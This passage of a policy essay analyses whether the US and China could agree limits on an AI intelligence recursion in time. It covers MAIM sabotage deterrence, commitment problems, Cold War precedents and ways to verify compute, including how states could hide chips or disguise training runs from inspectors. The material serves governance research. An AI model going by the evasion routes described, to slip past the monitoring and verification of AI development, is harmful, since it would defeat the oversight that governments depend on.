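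With an early, slow takeoff, SALT's thirty months would fit within the reaction time, provided the leading state stayed willing to negotiate as its advantage grew. With an early, fast takeoff, neither period would be long enough. Lifland and colleagues' forecast is closest to this case. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before the end of the year in which they expect a superhuman AI researcher.

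Governments could not use all of the reaction time, because they would first have to notice that a recursion had begun. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks with the company's cooperation, longer than an entire two-month takeoff. The acceleration it studied had started around October 2025, and METR published its findings in November 2026. Even with that cooperation, a clear answer was hard to get. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Two rival governments, with less access and more reason for suspicion, could spend much of their reaction time arguing about whether a recursion had begun.

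## Would deterrence hold while an agreement was being made?

Talks at the pace of SALT would last thirty months, and deterrence would have to work throughout. Under MAIM, a state must always be able to notice a dangerous project, decide how to respond and damage it before it succeeds. If a state loses that ability during the talks, its rival has much less to fear and less reason to sign.

### Four months to respond

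Let *d* be the time a state needs to detect a recursion, *c* the time to decide on a response, *a* the time to carry it out, and *T* the length of the takeoff. The threat of sabotage can deter only if *d* + *c* + *a* is less than *T*. For illustration, suppose that detection takes two months, the decision one and the attack one, and that a second attack takes two more months because the attacker must first find out whether the first worked.

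| Length of takeoff | Time left after the first attack | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 months | Try up to four more times |
| 6 months | 2 months | Try once more, at the last moment |
| 4 months | None | Finish its attack as the project succeeds |
| 1 month | None | Nothing, because the takeoff ends before anyone detects it |

The spare months matter because MAIM relies on escalating in steps. A government with time for only one attack has a reason to skip covert tampering and start with missiles.

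Both countries have to meet the condition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that a regime of threatened sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. If China could detect an American recursion in two months but the United States needed five to detect a Chinese one, then in a six-month takeoff China could respond in time, but the United States would be a month too late.

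### Days, months or years?

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, writes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a recursion might plausibly go too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks. Their own range of months to years includes takeoffs of two months, which would be too short in the example above, and of a year, which would be long enough.

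Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might not notice a very fast American takeoff in time, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. MAIM would therefore matter most for takeoffs of intermediate speed, when China would have both time and reason to intervene.

Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that if a recursion leaves too little time to respond, states could agree to act on an earlier warning sign. If the sign appears *e* months before the recursion, the condition relaxes to *d* + *c* + *a* < *T* + *e*. With a one-month takeoff and the four-month response above, the sign would have to appear more than three months before the recursion.

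Abecassis wants to set the trigger much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Later signs are hard to define, because AI's contribution to research grows gradually and a developer can always take one more small step. Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled by METR's measure in November without full recursion, and it is hard to say how much more would justify an attack.

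### What can a rival see?

Earlier warning signs are also more ambiguous. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when China is really preparing a national cloud computing service. An American attack would then start a needless conflict. The opposite mistake would be to miss a new model design that lets China reach superintelligence first.

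Counts of chips and data centres would also miss progress that comes from better algorithms. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built its R1 model with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Spies would also have to follow many laboratories, some with several sites. Arnold thinks this is easier for China because security at Western laboratories is lax, though Chinese companies reveal a good deal by releasing open models.

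Spying can raise tensions. A country that discovers foreign agents in its laboratories cannot easily tell whether they came to monitor its progress or to steal its methods. It may also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

A government with unclear evidence can wait for more or attack based on the evidence it has. Waiting lengthens *d*, and attacking early makes it more likely that the government is acting on a false alarm. Arnold fears that each side will expect the other to attack and will try to attack first.

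Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that escalation is unavoidable anyway without cooperation, and that clearer warnings and verification would reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger. It is less reassuring about the thirty months of talks, because the two sides would still be negotiating much of the verification that would help them see clearly.

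### Would anyone believe the threat?

Rehman and his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that either country could carry out the threat. As Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. They would also have no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

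Hendrycks and Khoja answer that lesser means of sabotage can do serious damage, and that a threat does not need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

That example also helps the critics, because if vague threats can deter a country from racing, they can also deter its rival from sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy, from the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason for China not to launch a cyberattack on an American AI project.

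A state could avoid retaliation by hiding its role in an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Mueller notes that attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less. The threats that are easiest to believe may therefore be too weak to stop a determined rival. Delaney replies that a state can show it is serious by escalating gradually, though this again depends on having time.

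### An alternative without sabotage

Mazarr proposes a different way to keep the peace, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather good intelligence on progress elsewhere and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to cripple, for example by hiding, dispersing and defending data centres and improving cybersecurity.

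He expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single step will give one country absolute dominance. He thinks the greater danger is a series of separate threats, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. He also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because assured retaliation, rather than readiness to strike first, kept the peace.

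In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience and want to avoid disrupting American progress. Neither proposal would slow AI down, so both are poor ways to gain time. Hidden and dispersed data centres would also be harder to inspect later. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, governments need less extra time. But he accepts that the pressure for violence could return if leaders believed that a single threshold would decide the contest.

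### Why promises may not prevent an attack

Even if both governments want peace, the one that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight while it still can. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon set out the argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies several other explanations of war.

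Suppose two states share something that yields 1 unit of wealth a month for 100 months, and either could win all of it in a war that costs each of them 15 units. One state is declining. It has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 units to it. In ten months its chance will be only 20 per cent. A war would then be worth 0.2 × 90 − 15 = 3 units, and its rival would have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the rival gives it everything for the first ten months, the declining state gets only 10 + 3 = 13 units by waiting, compared with 35 by fighting now.

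Both states would do better with a permanent equal split, which gives each 50 units. The rising state can promise one, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is stronger. The declining state could accept peace if the shift were slower. For example, if its chance of winning fell only to 45 per cent in those ten months, waiting would be worth up to 35.5 units.

An intelligence recursion could produce the faster kind of shift. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any American promise that would still bind the United States after it gained a decisive advantage, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it. He raises the possibility of building a safeguard into American AI systems, so that they would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a system without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and Beijing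 would also have to believe that the safeguard worked.

Fearon himself thinks AI will shift power less than many people fear. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. This would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could also add decoys or find other ways to deliver its weapons. In the example above, raising the cost of war from 15 to 45 units would make fighting now worth only 5, while waiting could be worth up to 10.

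This is a strong reason to doubt that China or Russia would have to strike before an American recursion finished. But as Mueller stresses, leaders act on what they believe, and they could be wrong about what AI can do. Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. China may also expect to copy American advances quickly. Russia has less hope of keeping up, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in its position might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

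The leading country may also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider wars to secure AI's advantages as well as wars to deny them to a rival.

A verified limit could solve the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power, so that peace would not depend on the stronger country's promises about its future behaviour. Talks alone would not prevent that shift if one side kept advancing during them. The side that was behind would have a reason to wait only while it believed it could still sabotage its rival's project later. If the rival began to move data centres underground, the side that was behind might think this was its last chance to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, whereas Mazarr recommends the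 opposite.

### How much time would sabotage add?

In the simplest version of RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would both grow faster if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Repeated play makes the competition worse, whereas in many such models rivals who expect to meet again can learn to cooperate.

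Abecassis has seen something similar in exercises where people play the two governments. The teams often sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he calls this a limited sample. Developers whose training run is damaged can return to an earlier saved version of the model. Destroying hardware is also difficult. Abecassis says the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

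If sabotage cut the speed of progress by a fifth, a twelve-month takeoff would take fifteen months. If it cut the speed by half, the takeoff would take twenty-four months, still less than the thirty months SALT took. A one-month takeoff would take only two months even at half speed, so steady sabotage adds the least time to the fastest takeoffs, when governments need it most. Nuclear explosions high above the United States might set AI back by years, as Delaney notes, but an attack on that scale would probably start the war deterrence was meant to prevent.

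In a rare numerical estimate, Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. On his definitions, the chance that attacks cause such a delay, whether or not the United States backs down, is 42 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements about events without a close precedent. Even if he is right, six months is a fifth of the time SALT took to negotiate.

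Fear of sabotage could slow an AI project before anyone attacked it, if only through the cost of protection. It could also make the developer hurry to finish before an attack. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why governments had not yet gone beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage AI projects.

More time to reach an agreement may not make the period safer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps et al. that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure how far their rivals' AI has advanced. Sabotage would prolong that period and give each side more reason to hide its work.

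An attack could also delay the negotiations. Almost fifteen months passed between the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the opening of SALT, partly because of the change of president. If sabotage delayed a rival's project by six months but interrupted the talks for fifteen, the two governments would have nine months less to reach an agreement.

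## How long would it take to build verification that rivals could accept?

Verifying an agreement on AI would require equipment and institutions that mostly do not exist yet. The time needed to build them depends on what the two sides want to check.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a useful test case, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors follow it. They would also ban undeclared runs of that size. This is less demanding than a cap on capability because neither country would have to stop training. But it would still require definitions, a count of chips, monitoring of the buildings that house them, evidence of what the chips did, inspectors, and a body to settle disputes.

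Most of the lead times below come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a report by Scher and Thiergart, two researchers at MIRI. The estimates cover both designing a mechanism and putting it into use, and they assume that governments around the world act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

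### Definitions

Negotiators would have to settle how much compute triggers the duty to declare, how to lower that threshold as algorithms improve, which chips count, and where one training run ends and the next begins. After training a model on a huge body of data, developers train it further to sharpen particular skills, and this later training can also make a model dangerous. Developers are also getting better at spreading one run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips, each too small to attract attention, could together carry out a large run.

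Panda and McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, call definitions "really annoying (and critical)" in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). SALT's delegations argued at length about which weapons counted as strategic, so six to twelve months seems a reasonable guess for agreeing on definitions for AI, though no published estimate supports it.

### Counting the chips

The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Inspectors would also need to know which buildings hold the chips, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from public sources, accounts for only 15 per cent of the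 chips.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register of chips in under a year, and inspectors could check it in the same time by counting chips at declared sites. New chips are easier to register than existing ones because so few companies can make them. Fewer than twenty factories produce the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features.

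Chips that are already hidden are much harder to find. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that training might use 40 per cent of a chip's capacity. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold Anthropic has proposed for testing. A site a tenth of that size, which satellites might miss, would need less than ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls.

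Once monitors follow every new chip from the factory, they only have to search for chips made before the agreement. Delay makes that search harder because the stock of untracked chips grows every year until tracking begins. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart list chip tracking among the work that must start early.

### Watching the buildings

Inspectors also need to know that registered chips stay where they are. The two sides could jointly run the cameras and the gates through which all equipment enters and leaves a data centre. The START treaty is a precedent for this kind of continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years for it.

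In an emergency, a country could cut the power to its chips, and its rival could confirm the shutdown in several ways. But the country would also be unable to use those chips for anything else, so a shutdown is more a last resort than a way to run an agreement for years.

### What did the chips do?

Large training runs and ordinary use of AI consist of the same basic arithmetic, so inspectors can learn little about how an owner uses chips by counting them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six sources of evidence, or "layers".

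| Layer | How it could expose an undeclared run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep protected logs of their work | Rivals do not trust each other's suppliers, and many existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the work declared | Nobody has yet shown how to prove that a cluster did only that work |
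| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors estimate the total work done and compare it with the declared total | A developer can disguise its work, and checking needs a computer both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors notice inconsistent answers | Depends on how well people lie |
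| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted signals reveal the project | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any layer could verify compliance alone, and that using the layers together would protect against the failure of any one. The three layers that rely on people need little preparation. A determined state could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

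One of the main technical ideas is partial re-running. The developer records its training data and saves copies of the model as training proceeds. A verifier picks short stretches of the training at random, repeats them on a separate computer and checks that the results match. The verified work must also account for enough of the chips' available hours that too few remain for a prohibited run.

The arithmetic is complicated because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that a developer declares at 10²⁵ operations might have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer could falsely claim to be repeating calculations and use the extra computation for something else. The separate computer is a bigger problem because it would handle some of a country's most valuable secrets, and neither side could easily be sure that no supplier had built a back door into it. Scher and Thiergart estimate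 one to five years for partial re-running.

Engineers have made some progress since then. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device for the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. For everything that passes, it records a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data. The developer keeps the original data, and a verifier can later demand any piece of it and check it against the recorded fingerprint. If a developer has falsified a fraction *p* of its records, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding one.

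Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but it would only collect evidence. Other people would still have to work out how to re-run the recorded work, judge whether it was legal, guard the building and find hidden chips. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, but it would not directly prevent the run. That offers less protection if the secret model can do useful AI research inside the building.

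The prototypes of 2026 are small, while the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Amodo is building a pilot system for re-running work on one rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls Lucid's test plan and publishes both failures and successes. These descriptions come from the companies themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates cryptographic proof of training as needing research. It found no prototype of a system that would require several parties to approve a training run before it could start.

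A quicker option is for developers to divide their chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, so the slow connections would severely slow them. A model answering written questions sends out only text, so it would work almost normally. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under a year, without inspectors reading any code. It might stop a model from producing images or video, and better methods of distributed training could make it ineffective. It still looks attractive for Daley's agreement, because developers could accept slow connections at sites where they had declared no training run, and closer monitoring only at the few where they had.

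### Inspectors and referees

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would put inspectors on site, and six would allow challenge inspections, which one side can demand when it suspects a violation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), is one of the proposals that would do both.

Panda warns AI researchers not to confuse two kinds of nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country is not diverting material from its civilian programme to weapons. Arms control inspectors check that a rival is keeping to terms the two governments negotiated. Daley's agreement needs elements of both, since inspectors would visit commercial data centres on behalf of a rival power. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines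 what each of the agency's methods offers AI governance.

Recruiting inspectors does not have to take long. The United States created an agency for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in January 1988, and its first inspections began that July. AI inspectors would need scarcer skills, and companies can pay people with those skills far more, so six to twelve months is an optimistic guess for recruiting them.

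Daley imagines a secretariat that the two countries would govern together to handle disputes. It would compare records of chip use with the chip register and ask for access when something looked wrong. The governments would decide in advance what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Baker and colleagues do not consider which organisations should do this work. A rough guess is that setting up the secretariat would take a year, or longer if the governments quarrel over who runs it.

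### The longest path

The table puts these steps together. Figures marked "guess" are rough estimates without a published source, and the others are Scher and Thiergart's.

| Step | Lead time | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 6 to 12 months (guess) | Nothing |
| Chip register and count | Under 1 year | Definitions |
| Joint monitoring of sites | Under 2 years | Definitions and a list of sites |
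| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Access to sites |
| Monitoring devices beside existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Research, then the chip register |
| Partial re-running | 1 to 5 years | Research and a computer both sides trust |
| New chips with secure monitoring built in | 2 to 5 years | Research, then mass production |
| Inspectors | 6 to 12 months (guess) | A decision to recruit them |
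| Body for disputes | About 1 year (guess) | Agreement on who controls it |

If governments settle the definitions in 6 to 12 months and then start on the chip register and site monitoring at the same time, they could have a basic system within two and a half to three years, since the slow connections, inspectors and secretariat would be ready in the meantime. The system could work sooner at a few important sites.

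The technology to show what chips did without revealing secrets would take the longest to develop. If serious research began in December 2026 alongside talks, partial re-running would be ready between December 2027 and December 2031. If governments waited to start the research until they had signed an agreement, which would happen in June 2029 at SALT's pace, it would be ready between June 2030 and June 2034. That is a delay of thirty months, the full length of the talks.

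Even the earlier dates depend on the urgency that Scher and Thiergart assume, and a few pilot projects on server racks are not evidence of it. Under ordinary budgets, the work would presumably take longer.

Panda and McKeon therefore advise experts to do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They also propose an exchange between verification experts, similar to the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Early work is cheap by the standards of AI companies and would be useful under most agreements. But Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, so a finished device might still go unused.

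### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban would sometimes require on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should live with, rather than technical calculations. There was also a risk that inspectors would spy. The two sides disagreed on other matters too, including how inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

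The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley draws on, think this kind of problem explains why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if the access one side needs is no more than the other can safely allow.

Daley doubts that better technology will be enough to close that gap. He argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse. Suppose inspectors receive a data centre's power readings to confirm that no large training run is under way. With better analysis they could detect smaller violations, but they might also work out how efficient their rival's training methods are. The rival would then want to share less data. That would leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents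 of the agreement at home could use to demand more access.

This is a plausible account of how talks could go wrong, though Daley offers it as a warning from history, not as something observed with AI. Some designs aim to break the connection he describes. A verifier that receives only fingerprints, and later learns only whether the records match, has much less to analyse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly describes the ideal as a scheme that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. But the tools that would come closest to this ideal also take the longest to build.

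### Paying in secrets

Governments in a hurry could give inspectors more access instead of waiting for better devices. Scher and Thiergart note that an inspector who can read the code running on a chip needs little new technology. To limit leaks, inspectors could live at the site and have restricted contact with home. If AI kept advancing quickly, what they had learned might be out of date within months or a couple of years.

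AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes much further and proposes "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. Companies already log most of this for their own purposes. The article argues that these inspectors could enforce even detailed rules, such as a ban on autonomous AI research, without any new inventions. It also says the arrangement could hold for many years while engineers developed something less intrusive.

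This would remove the five-year step. The remaining technical work would be finding the chips, which the article proposes to do using manufacturers' sales records, satellite pictures and electricity use. That may be enough for large projects, but as the threshold falls, this approach faces the problem Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

The article too quickly dismisses worries about secrecy by arguing that AI companies already leak so badly that inspectors would change little. A spy who steals a file gets part of a company's work, while an inspector with the proposed access could see nearly all of it as it happened. AI companies have been reluctant to give even American evaluators the access they promised. Under MAIM, inspectors would also learn what to sabotage. A government might accept all this after a bad enough scare, but it is hard to see one doing so in the present mood. Research on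 less revealing methods therefore still matters.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that no amount of preparation would make an agreement worthwhile. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect that courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it caught up. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance, and say that democracies often knew about violations and did nothing.

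They also think verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They would rather the United States went as fast as possible and denied China chips, manufacturing equipment and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's hold over such inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

Dodge and Hochberg's strongest point is about enforcement. Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody is willing to respond, and better sensors won't change that. Their technical argument, in a section they disclose was largely written by the AI model Claude, is weaker. It shows that inspectors would struggle to police what people do with a model, but Daley's agreement covers the training of models, which takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Their own policy also depends on knowing where chips go.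 They describe how restricted chips have reached the wrong buyers and how Chinese customers have rented access through cloud services. If Washington can close these gaps, it can do much of what a chip register would do. Otherwise, some restricted buyers will get around export controls too.

Verification can also be useful without catching every violation. Suppose a secret project takes six months and has a 20 per cent chance of exposure each month. The chance that it stays secret throughout is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Several of Baker and colleagues' layers working at once would lower that chance further, though not by as much as multiplying their separate chances of missing the project suggests, because a state that hid its chips in an unknown building with a small, loyal staff would avoid most of the layers together.

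Daley's case for a modest agreement is that it would provide warning. Both countries would go on developing AI, but each would be less likely to be surprised. Earlier warning would also help deterrence. In the earlier example of a four-month takeoff, a state had no time to spare after its first attack. If declarations and monitoring cut the time needed for detection from two months to two weeks, the state would have six weeks left after that attack.

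But that works only if the recursion involves a training run large enough to declare, rather than many smaller experiments below the threshold. The leading country must also want its rival to have the warning. Daley thinks it might if it expects its lead to be temporary, but not if it expects a decisive and lasting advantage.

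## Do crises speed agreement up?

The discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. They reached two agreements within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, but SALT I came nearly a decade after it. If a frightening event involving AI led to agreement as quickly as in 1963, Washington and Beijing might not need the thirty months that SALT's negotiators took, depending on what they were trying to agree on.

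### Agreements that followed a fright

Officials on both sides had discussed better communication between leaders before the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so to save time Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, which opened on 30 August.

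Work on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, began well before the Cuban missile crisis. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since October 1958, and the United States and Britain put forward a draft of the limited version in August 1962, two months before the crisis. The final talks in Moscow lasted only from 15 to 25 July 1963. The negotiators also avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests, because each country could detect the other kinds of test from outside its rival's territory.

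In August 1991, a failed coup in Moscow made American officials worry about who would control thousands of short-range nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. President George H. W. Bush's administration drew up a list of cuts in about three weeks. On 27 September he announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two leaders signed no treaty and arranged no inspections.

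A civilian accident had a similar effect. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that obliges them to report such accidents promptly. They could work from voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued in 1985.

| Crisis | Agreement | Time from the crisis | What each side had to check | What existed already |
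|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, ended 28 October 1962 | Hotline, 20 June 1963 | Just under 8 months | Whether the line worked | Earlier proposals |
| Cuban missile crisis | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | Just over 9 months | Explosions it could detect from abroad | Nearly five years of talks and a draft |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Convention on reporting accidents, 26 September 1986 | 5 months | Little, since fallout crosses borders | Voluntary guidelines |
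| Failed Soviet coup, ended 21 August 1991 | Matching cuts, complete by 5 October 1991 | Just over 6 weeks | Nothing by agreement | Weapons that commanders no longer much wanted |

Governments gave up little in most of these agreements. The superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground, and the United States carried out well over half of its tests after signing the treaty. Governments took until 1994 to adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports instead of inspectors.

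The cuts of 1991 were much larger. But the Soviet army was already leaving central Europe, and in 1990 Bush had cancelled plans for new short-range missiles and artillery shells there. American officials later said that Russia had not done everything it promised. Without agreed inspections, neither government could settle whether it had.

For AI, these cases suggest that a crisis could quickly lead to a hotline or a duty to report incidents. A limit on training would be more like SALT, because each side would need to check something it could not see from outside.

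### Crises that brought weapons instead

Other Cold War crises made agreement harder. After North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, American military spending roughly tripled. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, which wrecked a summit in Paris where leaders had hoped to make progress on a test ban. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy asked Congress for billions of dollars more for defence, and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing after a pause of nearly three years. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate on SALT II, which never came to a vote.

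The Cuban crisis had both effects. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. The Soviet missile build-up continued for the rest of the decade, though Moscow had probably already planned some of it.

There are too few cases to establish a rule, but the quick agreements mostly dealt with dangers that neither government wanted, such as a misunderstanding, fallout or a stolen warhead. The build-ups came when a government concluded that its rival had been aggressive or that it had itself been too weak. Governments could interpret the same AI incident as a shared danger or as evidence of a rival's aggression or their own weakness.

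### From Woodside to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi held their countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi appeared serious about wanting an emergency channel. Officials from both governments met in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two presidents met in Lima and reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons.

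The Geneva talks then lapsed. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue them and found little interest. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) attributes the lapse mainly to staffing: general diplomats and White House officials had run the talks, and no institution with technical knowledge and authority over advanced models supported them. Sullivan has a reason to blame his successors, but both explanations could be true, since a permanent office with its own experts would have been harder for an uninterested president to neglect.

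Anthropic's Mythos model revived the talks in the spring of 2026 because its skill at breaking into software alarmed the US and Chinese governments. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials were quietly discussing an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. After that summit, China's foreign ministry said the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The US government had not made a similar statement when Asia Society published its briefing in June.

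After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the United States and China had established a dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The Chinese announcement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, is almost the same, but uses "AI" where the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs.

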